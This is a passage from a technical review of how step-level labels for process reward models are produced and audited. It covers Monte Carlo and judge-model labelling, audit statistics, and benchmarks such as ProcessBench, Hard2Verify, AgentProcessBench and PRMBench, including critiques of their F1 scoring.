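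If the 160 steps are independent, the confidence interval around 86% extends about five points either way. A more serious limitation is that the main training data came from a different labeller, which used a much smaller completer and twice as many continuations. GSM8K is also the easier of the two datasets in *Math-Shepherd*, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are on competition problems.

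Xie and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test data. They also tested a correction for false positives. If a continuation reaches the right answer but a judge model finds a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure. The table below covers four of the seven completers they tried, with judges of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

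| Completer | Monte Carlo alone | Corrected by 7B judge | Corrected by 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665, 0.650 | 0.691, 0.717 | 0.706, 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665, 0.671 | 0.693, 0.729 | 0.703, 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610, 0.521 | 0.682, 0.685 | 0.710, 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631, 0.549 | 0.667, 0.680 | 0.672, 0.634 |

With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rises from 0.610 to 0.682 and its F1 from 0.521 to 0.685, while with the larger judge they reach 0.710 and 0.709. The text of the paper illustrates the gain with the larger judge's accuracy and the smaller judge's F1.

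Larger completers did not reliably give better labels. The specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters was more accurate than the general model with 32 billion. A more capable completer also recovers from wrong steps more often, as in the math-22 example.

It is possible to work out from these results how many wrong steps the labels caught. Accuracy and F1 together determine the share of all steps that belong to the class being detected and have the right label:

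F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rises from 21% to 35% with the larger judge. The correction can only change labels from "correct" to "wrong", so it can't increase the number of correct steps that the labeller accepts. The detected class must therefore be the wrong steps. Applying the same arithmetic to all the published results implies that 45% to 59% of the steps in the subset are wrong, assuming every result comes from the same steps.

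On that basis, the uncorrected labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caught only 36% to 47% of the wrong steps, and the correction raised this to between 60% and 79%. The original accuracy of 61% also looks worse, because always giving the more common label would be right on 50% to 59% of the steps. These figures come from a subset with an unusually high share of errors, so they don't measure accuracy on ordinary training data. They are still strong evidence that these labels miss many errors, and that later self-correction is a large part of the reason.

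### How judge labels go wrong

A judge model can accept a false step because the argument seems plausible, or reject a valid one because the argument is too hard for it to evaluate. Running the judge again may well produce the same mistake, whereas sampling a second batch of continuations at least gives a new estimate of the success rate.

Judges also differ in the kind of mistake they tend to make. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the 2024 model that had produced their judge labels, on ProcessBench. On the Omni-MATH problems, it located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed solutions but accepted 90.9% of the sound ones. It was mostly too lenient, so a training set it labelled would contain many undetected errors. QwQ-32B-Preview, also from 2024, located the first error in 61.4% of the flawed solutions on OlympiadBench but accepted only 54.6% of the sound ones, so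 its labels would include many false alarms.

The prompt can shift this balance. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its prompt says to label a step "bad" unless it verifiably helps towards an answer. A true statement that only repeats the question is therefore bad, as is a claim that the retrieved documents don't support, even if it is true. The model also receives the right answer and the entire trajectory (the agent's searches, reasoning and answer). This helps it recognise a wrong answer, but may also make it too harsh on a reasonable search that happened to fail.

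QwQ-32B marked 35.9% of the 109,664 steps as bad under a demanding standard, so this figure does not estimate how often the agent made a false statement. An audit of these labels has to use the same standard.

### The PRO-Step audits

In the first of two checks by Kim and colleagues, members of the research team labelled 50 trajectories using the judge's criteria and agreed with it on 84% of the steps. If they rated the same share of steps good as QwQ-32B did in the whole dataset, chance agreement would be about 54% and kappa would be about 0.65.

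The average trajectory in the dataset has 3.5 steps, so the reviewers probably labelled about 170 steps. If those steps were independent, the confidence interval would be about five or six points either way. Treating each trajectory as a single observation widens it to ten points either way, from 74% to 94%. The audit is good evidence that the labels are far from random, but the labeller's error rate could still be one step in twelve or one in four. Kim and colleagues don't say how many people labelled each trajectory or whether they could see the judge's labels.

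The second check was larger but involved no human labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 500 steps held out from PRM training, using the same criteria. It agreed with QwQ-32B on 402 of the 499 steps with valid labels (80.6%), for a kappa of 0.61. Kim and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, a category that begins at 0.61 on a widely used scale. Allowing for sampling error, the true value is roughly between 0.54 and 0.68, so the result is equally compatible with the lower category, "moderate".

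The published totals are enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix:

| | Opus says bad | Opus says good |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B says bad | 186 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B says good | 58 | 216 |

With Opus as the reference, QwQ-32B caught 186 of 244 bad steps, a recall of 76%. The totals for "good" are similar, 274 and 255, despite this disagreement, because the differences in the two directions largely cancel out.

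Agreement also varied a great deal with the type of step. The intervals below are approximate and treat the steps as independent.

| Type of step | Steps audited | Share of the training data | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 28.3% | 91.0% | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Search | 249 | 71.2% | 77.1% | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 0.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 | −0.16 to 0.40 |

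A kappa of 0.12 is hardly better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the subjectivity of judging whether a reasoning step adds useful information, and note that reasoning steps are only a tenth of the audit. They are an even smaller part of the training data, so the low agreement on them has little effect on the labels as a whole. Agreement on searches was moderate, and it matters much more than agreement on answers because searches are over 70% of the data.

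None of these kappas measures agreement with people. Two models can share a misconception, and these two also used the same criteria, so some of their agreement may come from consistently applying the same questionable rule. If Opus were right on 90% of the steps, QwQ-32B could agree with it on 80.6% and be right on anywhere from 71% to 91%, depending on how often both models made the same mistake. The second audit helps find types of step with unstable labels, but the accuracy estimate still depends on the 50 trajectories that people labelled.

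### Auditing labels after filtering

Consensus filtering shows how often the Monte Carlo and judge labels conflict. When Zhang and colleagues applied it, only about 40% of their solutions remained, so the labels conflicted on about 60%. If each solution has one correct error location, at least one labeller is wrong whenever the two differ. Their error rates therefore add up to at least about 60% and average at least about 30%. The comparison can't show how many of the errors come from each labeller, and it misses solutions on which both make the same mistake.

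Gan and colleagues found a similar rate of conflict in a different domain. They kept a trajectory only if its Monte Carlo labels matched those of a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, at every step, which left 23,100 of 55,200 trajectories (42%). Trajectories have three steps on average, and each discarded one contains at least one disagreement, so the two methods agreed on at most about 81% of steps. Their overall shares of positive labels were nevertheless close, at 55.9% for the Monte Carlo method and 53.0% for the judge. As with the two models in PRO-Step, similar totals are poor evidence of agreement on individual steps.

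The researchers then built a test set of 150 examples held out from PRM training. They inspected all 450 step labels and corrected the 46 (10.2%) that they considered inconsistent with the reasoning. The margin of error for this percentage is about three percentage points if the labels are treated as independent, and about five if each example is treated as one observation.

Gan and colleagues don't report which way the labels were corrected, so even a precise error rate wouldn't determine recall on bad steps. In their filtered training data, 46% of the labels are negative. If the test set has the same share, and all 46 mistakes were bad steps labelled good, recall on bad steps would be about 82%. If all 46 were good steps labelled bad, recall would be 100%, but 22% of the negative labels would be wrong.

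The result probably describes labels that had passed the filter, although the description of the test set doesn't make this explicit. If so, it can't be applied to the 58% of trajectories that the filter removed, each of which had at least one disputed label. It also wouldn't show how accurate either labelling method is on its own.

The checking method may also have made the labels look more accurate than they were. Reviewers saw each step's existing label and needed a reason to overrule it. This can make them more likely to miss an error, especially a subtle one, than if they had assessed the step from scratch. If 15% of the labels were wrong and reviewers let a third of those stand, they would correct 10% of all labels, which is almost exactly what Gan and colleagues report. Their results don't show that this happened, but the design can't rule it out.

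A developer who can't run a blind audit could measure this effect by reversing some labels before the review. If reviewers caught only 70% of the reversed labels, a correction rate of 10.2% would suggest a true error rate of about 15%. Reversed labels may be easier to spot than the labeller's own mistakes, in which case 15% would be too low.

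## Benchmarks that ask for the first wrong step

An audit measures one labeller on one developer's training data, so it is a poor way to compare labellers. In a benchmark, every labeller assesses the same solutions and is scored against the same human labels. ProcessBench is the usual benchmark for locating errors in mathematical solutions.

### The ProcessBench task

ProcessBench consists of 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each set. The share of solutions with a wrong step still rises from 52% in GSM8K to 76% in Omni-MATH, because more of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain one.

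Some of the twelve models split their solutions into many fragments and others into a few dense paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to redo the paragraph breaks without changing the text. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The average solution has between five and nine steps, depending on the set.

The labeller receives the problem and the whole solution and has to return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For math-22, the cosine problem discussed earlier, the right output is 2. A prompted language model can end its critique with this number, but a PRM returns a score for every step, and the researcher has to convert those scores into an index.

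### From step scores to a location

Evaluators usually convert step scores into an answer by choosing a threshold and reporting the first step that scores below it as the first wrong step. Suppose a PRM gave the four steps of math-22 the (invented) scores 0.97, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Predicted location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1 | Misses the error |
| 0.30 | 3 | One step late |
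| 0.50 | 2 | Right |
| 0.95 | 1 | One step early |

Raising the threshold can move the predicted location earlier but never later. It can therefore only hurt accuracy on sound solutions, where the right output is −1. On flawed solutions it can help or hurt, depending on whether the PRM's prediction was too late or already too early.

Many PRMs are classifiers that label each step "correct" or "incorrect", and Zheng and colleagues used those labels directly. Only two PRMs, both from Skywork, needed a threshold, because their scores have no natural dividing line. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K.

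### Working through F1 on Omni-MATH

ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. Two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B illustrate how it behaves. One was trained on the Monte Carlo labels of Math-Shepherd and the other on the human labels of PRM800K. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reducing the noise in Monte Carlo labels, lists both models' results on Omni-MATH. The counts in brackets are based on the 759 flawed and 241 sound solutions in that set.

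| Training labels | Flawed solutions with the error located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 4.0% (30) | 95.0% (229) | 7.7 |
| PRM800K | 29.8% (226) | 86.3% (208) | 44.3 |

The first PRM's F1 is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / (4.0 + 95.0) = 7.7. An ordinary average would be 49.5, even though the PRM finds only one error in twenty-five. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it can never be more than twice the smaller of its two components. A labeller that always answers −1 is right on every sound solution but finds no errors, so its F1 is 0.

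The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels does much better on easy problems than on harder ones. Its F1 on GSM8K is 62.5, against 68.2 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, so a developer who tested only on grade-school problems would conclude that the two were nearly equal.

### What F1 hides

Two labellers with the same F1 can suit different uses. The best PRM in *SCAN*, which learned from denoised Monte Carlo labels, has an F1 of 44.2 on Omni-MATH, about the same as that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. But the *SCAN* PRM locates 37.8% of the errors and accepts only 53.1% of the sound solutions. If these rates held on a collection in which 80% of the solutions were sound, the PRM trained on PRM800K would be right on 75% of the solutions and the *SCAN* PRM on 50%.

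F1 also gives no credit for near misses. A labeller that puts the error in math-22 at step 3 scores the same as one that accepts the whole solution, though its labels would do less damage as training data. If "correct" means that the whole prefix is correct, the first labeller gets only step 2 wrong, while the second gets steps 2 and 3 wrong and would also get every later step wrong in a longer solution.

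Near misses seem to be common among Monte Carlo labels. Ding and colleagues used the human labels in ProcessBench to check Monte Carlo labels from four completers, with eight continuations per step. A completer's labels were most reliable on problems it could usually solve. When it put the error at the wrong step on these problems, it was mostly close to the step that humans had marked, and mostly too late. This fits a completer that recovers from the first mistake and fails only after another one or two. On problems it could rarely solve, it tended to place the error too early, because its continuations failed to reach the right answer even from correct steps. An exact-match score would count all of these misplaced labels as equally wrong.

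F1 also doesn't show whether a labeller missed an error or flagged it at the wrong step. An accuracy of 4.0% on flawed solutions could mean that the PRM accepted 96% of them, or that it flagged most of them at the wrong step. Its 95.0% acceptance of sound solutions suggests that it rarely flags anything, but the benchmark score alone isn't enough to tell. Misplaced errors are a problem for a developer who trains a PRM on the step labels, but are tolerable for one who only wants to discard flawed solutions.

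### Why published scores may not be comparable

PRM scores depend partly on the threshold. When Zheng and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each problem set, the F1 of Skywork's larger PRM rose from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, and its average over the four sets rose by just under two points. The threshold chosen on GSM8K had been too strict for harder problems. With that threshold, the PRM accepted only 31.9% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 48.1% with the one chosen for OlympiadBench.

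Jia and colleagues chose thresholds on the MATH set instead, for three PRMs with numerical scores. They also used MATH to choose a training setting for their own PRM, after trying twenty values. MATH then no longer works as a clean test for any of these four models, but it still makes up a quarter of their averages. With a Qwen backbone of 7 billion parameters, their PRM averages 40.2 and the runner-up 38.1. Without MATH, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, so about half of the lead disappears. (With a smaller Llama backbone their lead is large either way.)

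The number of samples can matter far more. Zheng and colleagues ran each open model eight times per solution and took the most common answer, but they ran GPT-4o and o1-mini only once. For GPT-4o they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 with voting, almost ten points above GPT-4o's 61.9. In the greedy results they also published for the open models, QwQ averaged 49.1, almost thirteen points below GPT-4o.

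QwQ seems to be an extreme case. The same change lowers the scores of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by only about three points each, so greedy decoding may just work badly for QwQ. Still, a prompted model's score means little without the number of samples and how they were drawn.

The overall F1 for the same outputs can depend on how it is calculated. Zheng and colleagues compute F1 for each problem set and average the four results, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 solutions in each harder set. Ding and colleagues do the same in their main comparison, but when they test removing parts of their method, they calculate a single F1 over all 3,400 solutions. The published accuracies are enough to compute both versions for the two PRMs above.

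| Training labels | Average of four F1 scores | One F1 over all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 22.8 |
| PRM800K | 56.5 | 53.9 |

A reader who compared one PRM's score from the first column with the other's from the second would be off by up to six points.

Scores reported under the same method name may also not be comparable. The best *SCAN* model averages 59.1 in Ding and colleagues' paper, while "SCAN" averages 29.1 in Jia and colleagues' comparison, with the same backbone. The two papers used different training data, though both choices are reasonable. Ding and colleagues had recent Qwen and Llama models write and label solutions to MATH problems. Jia and colleagues applied the denoising procedure to the older Math-Shepherd data, so that every method in their comparison would start from similar material.

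PRM800K contains some of the problems that appear in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues removed these problems before training their PRM on it. A PRM trained with the overlapping problems left in has an advantage on the MATH set.

### Scores since 2024

In Zheng and colleagues' December 2024 comparison, the best PRM was the one they had trained on PRM800K, which averaged 56.5. The next best averaged 42.1. Among the prompted models, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. Developers have since replaced these models.

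PRMs improved quickly in 2025, when researchers began to include labels from large judge models in the training data. Ding and colleagues list averages of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which came out of Zhang and colleagues' work on consensus filtering, and 74.3 for UniversalPRM-7B. In October, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen PRM and called it the state of the art. That can only be true among PRMs, since o1-mini had scored almost ten points higher the year before.

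ProcessBench therefore still separated PRMs from one another in 2025. None of these scores comes from a 2026 frontier model, so they don't show whether it still separates the strongest prompted models. It has little room to do so, because o1-mini already scored 93.2 on GSM8K. With scores that high, unmeasured mistakes in the human labels could account for a lead of two or three points. Sampling error is a smaller obstacle, at only about one point either way on the four-set average for a model at o1-mini's level.

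Its solutions are also dated, since they come from models from 2024 or earlier, and they mostly answer problems with a single checkable result. A labeller that can solve such a problem can compare its own answer with the solution's and get a strong hint about whether the solution contains an error before checking any steps. This doesn't work for proofs, or when the solution comes from a model as capable as the labeller.

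### Hard2Verify: proofs by frontier models

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test labellers under those harder conditions. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the shortlists for the previous two IMOs, and the 2024 Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps. The researchers removed unsuitable responses, such as those with only a few very dense steps, which left 200 responses with 1,860 steps in total. Of these responses, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, most of which require a proof.

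The labelling took a team of 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Of these annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and all could consult the official solutions and use software, including language models. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it another 63, and each response went through three rounds of review. Pandit and colleagues report no rate of agreement between annotators, so the remaining error in the labels is unknown here as well.

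A step counts as correct only if it is true and sufficiently justified, so an appeal to a theorem fails if the solution hasn't shown that the theorem's conditions hold. A step that rests on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if its own logic is sound. An omission has no step of its own, so if a proof overlooks a case, under the guidelines annotators mark the step that states the conclusion.

By this standard, 42% of the steps are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. Across all three models, the published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 responses are fully correct.

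There are three tasks. In the step-level task, the labeller marks every step. The response-level task uses the same output, and a response counts as correct only if the labeller accepted all its steps. In the third task, first-error identification, the labeller finds the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. All three use "balanced F1", which is ProcessBench F1 applied to steps in the first task and to whole responses in the other two.

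Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models and PRMs. The table gives percentages for seven of them.

| Labeller | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Step-level F1 | Response-level F1 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
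| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The labellers differ almost entirely in how well they catch wrong steps. Every labeller in the table accepts at least 88% of the correct steps, but the share of wrong steps caught ranges from 10% to 79%. Weak labellers approve nearly every step, including ones with clear gaps. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro states a general identity but proves it at only one point. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

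A good ProcessBench score is a poor guide to these results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same task here, where it located the error in 2 of 158 flawed responses. The Qwen PRM drops from 78.3 to 37.3. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, solver strength and strictness of the standard, among other things, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. A labeller that has learned to look for false statements may not flag true statements that lack a proof.

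Pandit and colleagues say that scores like the Qwen PRM's 37.3 are well below random guessing, which they assume would score 50. That baseline is right for the step-level task but too high for first-error identification, where the labeller must also locate the error. With an average of 9.3 steps per response, a labeller that reported an error half the time and picked the step at random would be right on 50% of the error-free responses and about 5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of about 10. The PRM's score is therefore poor but clearly better than chance.

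#### Unnoticed errors and misplaced errors

Hard2Verify scores both whole responses and error locations, so it can show what ProcessBench F1 does not. The researchers located the first error in two ways. They asked for the location directly, which gave the scores in the table above, and they also took the first step that the labeller had marked wrong in its step-level output. Combining the second set of locations with the response-level results gives the following counts for the 158 flawed responses.

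| Labeller | Error located | Error reported at the wrong step | No error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 107 | 41 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 62 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 81 | 45 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 55 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 22 | 126 |

GPT-5 reported an error in 94% of the flawed responses, and most of its failures came from choosing a different first wrong step from the labeled one. GPT-4.1 reported no error in most of the flawed responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120B correctly located the same number of errors, but Gemini reported no error in less than half as many flawed responses as gpt-oss-120B.

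Some of the misplaced errors may result from the labelling convention. If a proof overlooks a case, the human annotators mark the conclusion as the first wrong step, so a labeller that marks the point where the case should have appeared is counted as wrong. The published counts don't show how often this happened, or how many of the 41 were off by a single step.

#### Prompts, effort and sample size

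Deriving the location of the first error from step labels, instead of asking for it directly, raised Gemini's first-error F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that marking every step forces models to inspect the solution more closely, which helps only those able to do so. A change of prompt can therefore move a score by ten points in either direction, which is as large as many of the gaps between models.

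Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting also increased its step-level F1, from 61.5 to 74.6. But sampling gpt-oss-20B up to sixteen times at low effort and taking the majority label for each step made almost no difference. Voting can only remove mistakes that vary from run to run, and a model that misses a gap in a proof at low effort probably misses it every time. The large gain that QwQ made from voting on ProcessBench therefore does not hold in general.

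The researchers also had the three solvers label their own responses, and on most problems they labelled a higher share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low bar, however, because a labeller that marks every step "correct" is right as often as the solver was, and any ability to catch errors without many false alarms puts it ahead. Gemini accepted more of its own correct steps than of GPT-5's (92.9% against 85.1%), but it caught the smallest share of wrong steps in its own responses. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's responses, so Gemini's low catch rate may be due more to the errors than to bias towards its own work.

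Only 42 of the benchmark's responses have no wrong steps, which limits how finely it can rank labellers. When asked directly for the location of the first error, GPT-5 accepted 33 of the 42 as correct (79%), with a margin of error of about twelve points either way. Its first-error F1 of 69.7 has a margin of about seven points. These margins are small enough to show that GPT-5 outperforms the weaker half of the models, but too large to rank models that score within a few points of one another.

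The PRM results appear to be based on even fewer responses. Pandit and colleagues tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 random responses from the benchmark itself. The published percentages for the Qwen PRMs match a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed responses, so they seem to cover only half of the benchmark. These scores are very imprecise whichever half they cover, and they are also somewhat inflated if it is the half used for tuning. Either way, they don't come from the same set of responses as the prompted models' scores.

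### AgentProcessBench: step labels for tool use

Errors in tool use differ from errors in a proof. An agent that searches the web, edits files or handles a customer's request can take a step that can't be undone, or one that is neither wrong nor helpful, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can label such steps.

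The benchmark has 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps by the agent. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks, taken in equal numbers from four existing test sets:

- HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles
- GAIA, with research tasks on the open web
- BFCL, which tests calls to software functions over several turns
- τ²-Bench, with long customer-service conversations governed by a company's policies

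A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, which includes spotting and repairing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action unchanged. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or turns to an unrelated part of the task. The neutral label is mainly there to avoid penalizing exploration, since an agent often has to try something to find out how its environment works. PRM800K also has a neutral label, but uses it for valid steps in an argument.

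Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could also see labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have biased both annotators in the same direction. Fan and colleagues therefore had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the models' labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of the steps, which the researchers took as evidence that the models' labels introduced no substantial bias. That is plausible, but the five-point drop could also have occurred because seeing the same suggestions made the original annotators agree somewhat more. The benchmark also tests two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, and any such influence would favour them.

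Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which a model's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model puts the first −1 at the correct step or correctly assigns no −1. The researchers tested 20 models or settings.

| Labeller | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
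| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most steps are correct. The published label shares imply that about 63% of the steps are +1, so a labeller that always answered +1 would have about that step accuracy. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct do worse than that, and Qwen3-30B, the best open model that the researchers ran themselves, does only about six points better. Unlike ProcessBench F1, neither measure corrects for label imbalance.

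The mistakes resemble those on Hard2Verify. Fan and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B both gave +1 too readily, Qwen more so. The models had the most trouble recognising neutral steps, which they also mostly labelled +1. Often only later steps show whether a search was useful, and the labeller still has to connect the search to those steps even though it sees the whole trajectory.

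Extra reasoning usually helps here, but not always. Qwen3-8B's step accuracy rises from 57.1% to 63.2% when it reasons before answering. But GPT-5.2 with thinking scores lower than its chat version on the two sets with long exchanges, by about seven points on BFCL and five on τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because chat models have had more training on dialogue. A model that locates errors well in mathematics may therefore not label an agent's steps as well.

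Part of the difficulty may lie in the labelling rules. Fan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of the trajectories, rewarding it for matching the human labels, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Some of that gain could come from better judgement, and some from learning how these annotators distinguish a neutral step from a wrong one. Some could also come from familiarity with the tasks, if the 200 test trajectories include attempts at tasks the model saw in training.

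## Benchmarks with deliberately inserted errors

In the benchmarks above, people have to find mistakes that models happened to make. Experts need many hours for this and still miss some errors. A researcher can avoid the search by inserting errors into solutions known to be correct. A language model rewrites or adds steps to introduce a specified kind of error, and the researcher records its location as the reference label. This takes little expert time and yields as many examples of each kind of error as the researcher wants.

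### How PRMBench inserts errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* from fully correct solutions in PRM800K. They gave GPT-4o the problem, the answer, the solution and a description of one type of error, and asked for a flawed version that looked plausible. GPT-4o could change the question as well as the steps, and had to list the steps it had modified and the steps that now contained errors. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. An average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

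Eight of the nine categories contain errors, with 750 to 758 items each. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong steps that two labellers caught in early 2025.

| Category | What GPT-4o inserts | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Non-circular logic | An argument that returns to its starting point | 22.8% | 66.2% |
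| Empirical soundness | A false statement | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Step consistency | A contradiction with another step | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Domain consistency | A rule that holds only elsewhere | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great certainty | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered, convincing statement | 44.3% | 39.3% |
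| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing | – | – |

The ninth category has 165 items, all correct solutions, some of them written by QwQ-32B-Preview. It tests whether a labeller accepts several ways of reaching the same answer.

In one redundancy item, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the task is to find the value of 1,000,000 lire in dollars. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and multiplies by 1,000,000 to get $1,250. GPT-4o added two steps, one repeating the division and the other repeating the multiplication. Both added steps are correct and the answer is still right, so a labeller that checks correctness should accept them. Song and colleagues count them as errors because they use extra computation and make the solution less clear. Under the PRM800K instructions such steps would be neutral, a label that researchers often merge with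 "correct". The 5.4% in the table therefore doesn't show that the Qwen PRM misses mistakes. GPT-4o had an advantage here because it was prompted to give a separate redundancy score.

In the missing-condition example, the task is to find all x such that (√(x − 3))² = 5. The altered solution replaces the left side with |x − 3| and gets x = 8 and x = −2. But the square root requires x to be at least 3, so −2 is not a solution.

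The deceptive example concerns the mean value theorem, by which a smooth function's average rate of change over an interval equals its rate of change at some point inside. The problem asks for a proof that a function with three components has a single point where this holds for all three. The original solution refutes the claim with the function (sin r, cos r, r) between 0 and π. The first component requires cos r = 0, so r = π/2, but the second requires sin r = 2/π, and sin(π/2) is 1. GPT-4o replaced the counterexample with a confident proof that extends the theorem to three components. The proof is wrong because the theorem guarantees a point for each component separately, and the three points may differ.

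Inserting an error determines where the first mistake is, but not whether the later steps count as wrong. PRMBench's instructions to GPT-4o require every error step to be a modified step, so a step copied from the original should count as correct even if it now depends on the error. The benchmark's averages are consistent with this rule. The first wrong step is on average number 7.8 of 13.4, so marking all later steps wrong would give more than six wrong steps per solution, but the average is 2.1. A labeller that applies prefix correctness will therefore lose points on PRMBench for flags that are correct under that criterion.

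### PRMScore and negative F1

PRMBench combines two F1 scores:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1_neg + w₂ × F1

PRMScore is a weighted sum of F1, which treats "correct" as the class to detect, and negative F1, which treats "wrong" as that class. Song and colleagues say the weights were chosen to separate models as much as possible, but they don't give the values. The detailed results in their appendix fit weights of 0.5 each. For example, GPT-4o's F1 of 86.9 and negative F1 of 46.7 average 66.8, which is its published PRMScore. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that uses the same measure, states weights of 0.5. Both papers cite ProcessBench for the measure, although ProcessBench calculates F1 over whole solutions.

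About 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong. A labeller that accepts every step would have an F1 of about 91 and a negative F1 of 0, which gives a PRMScore of about 46. A labeller that flips a coin for each step would score about 43. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50.0, with 50% accuracy on both correct and wrong steps, but a random guesser can reach 50 only by flagging about 16% of the steps. A PRM that scores 47 may therefore be better than coin flipping.

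### Results from early 2025 and later

The table shows some of the original results, which are now history.

| Labeller | PRMScore | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 68.8 | 89.0% | 49.8% |
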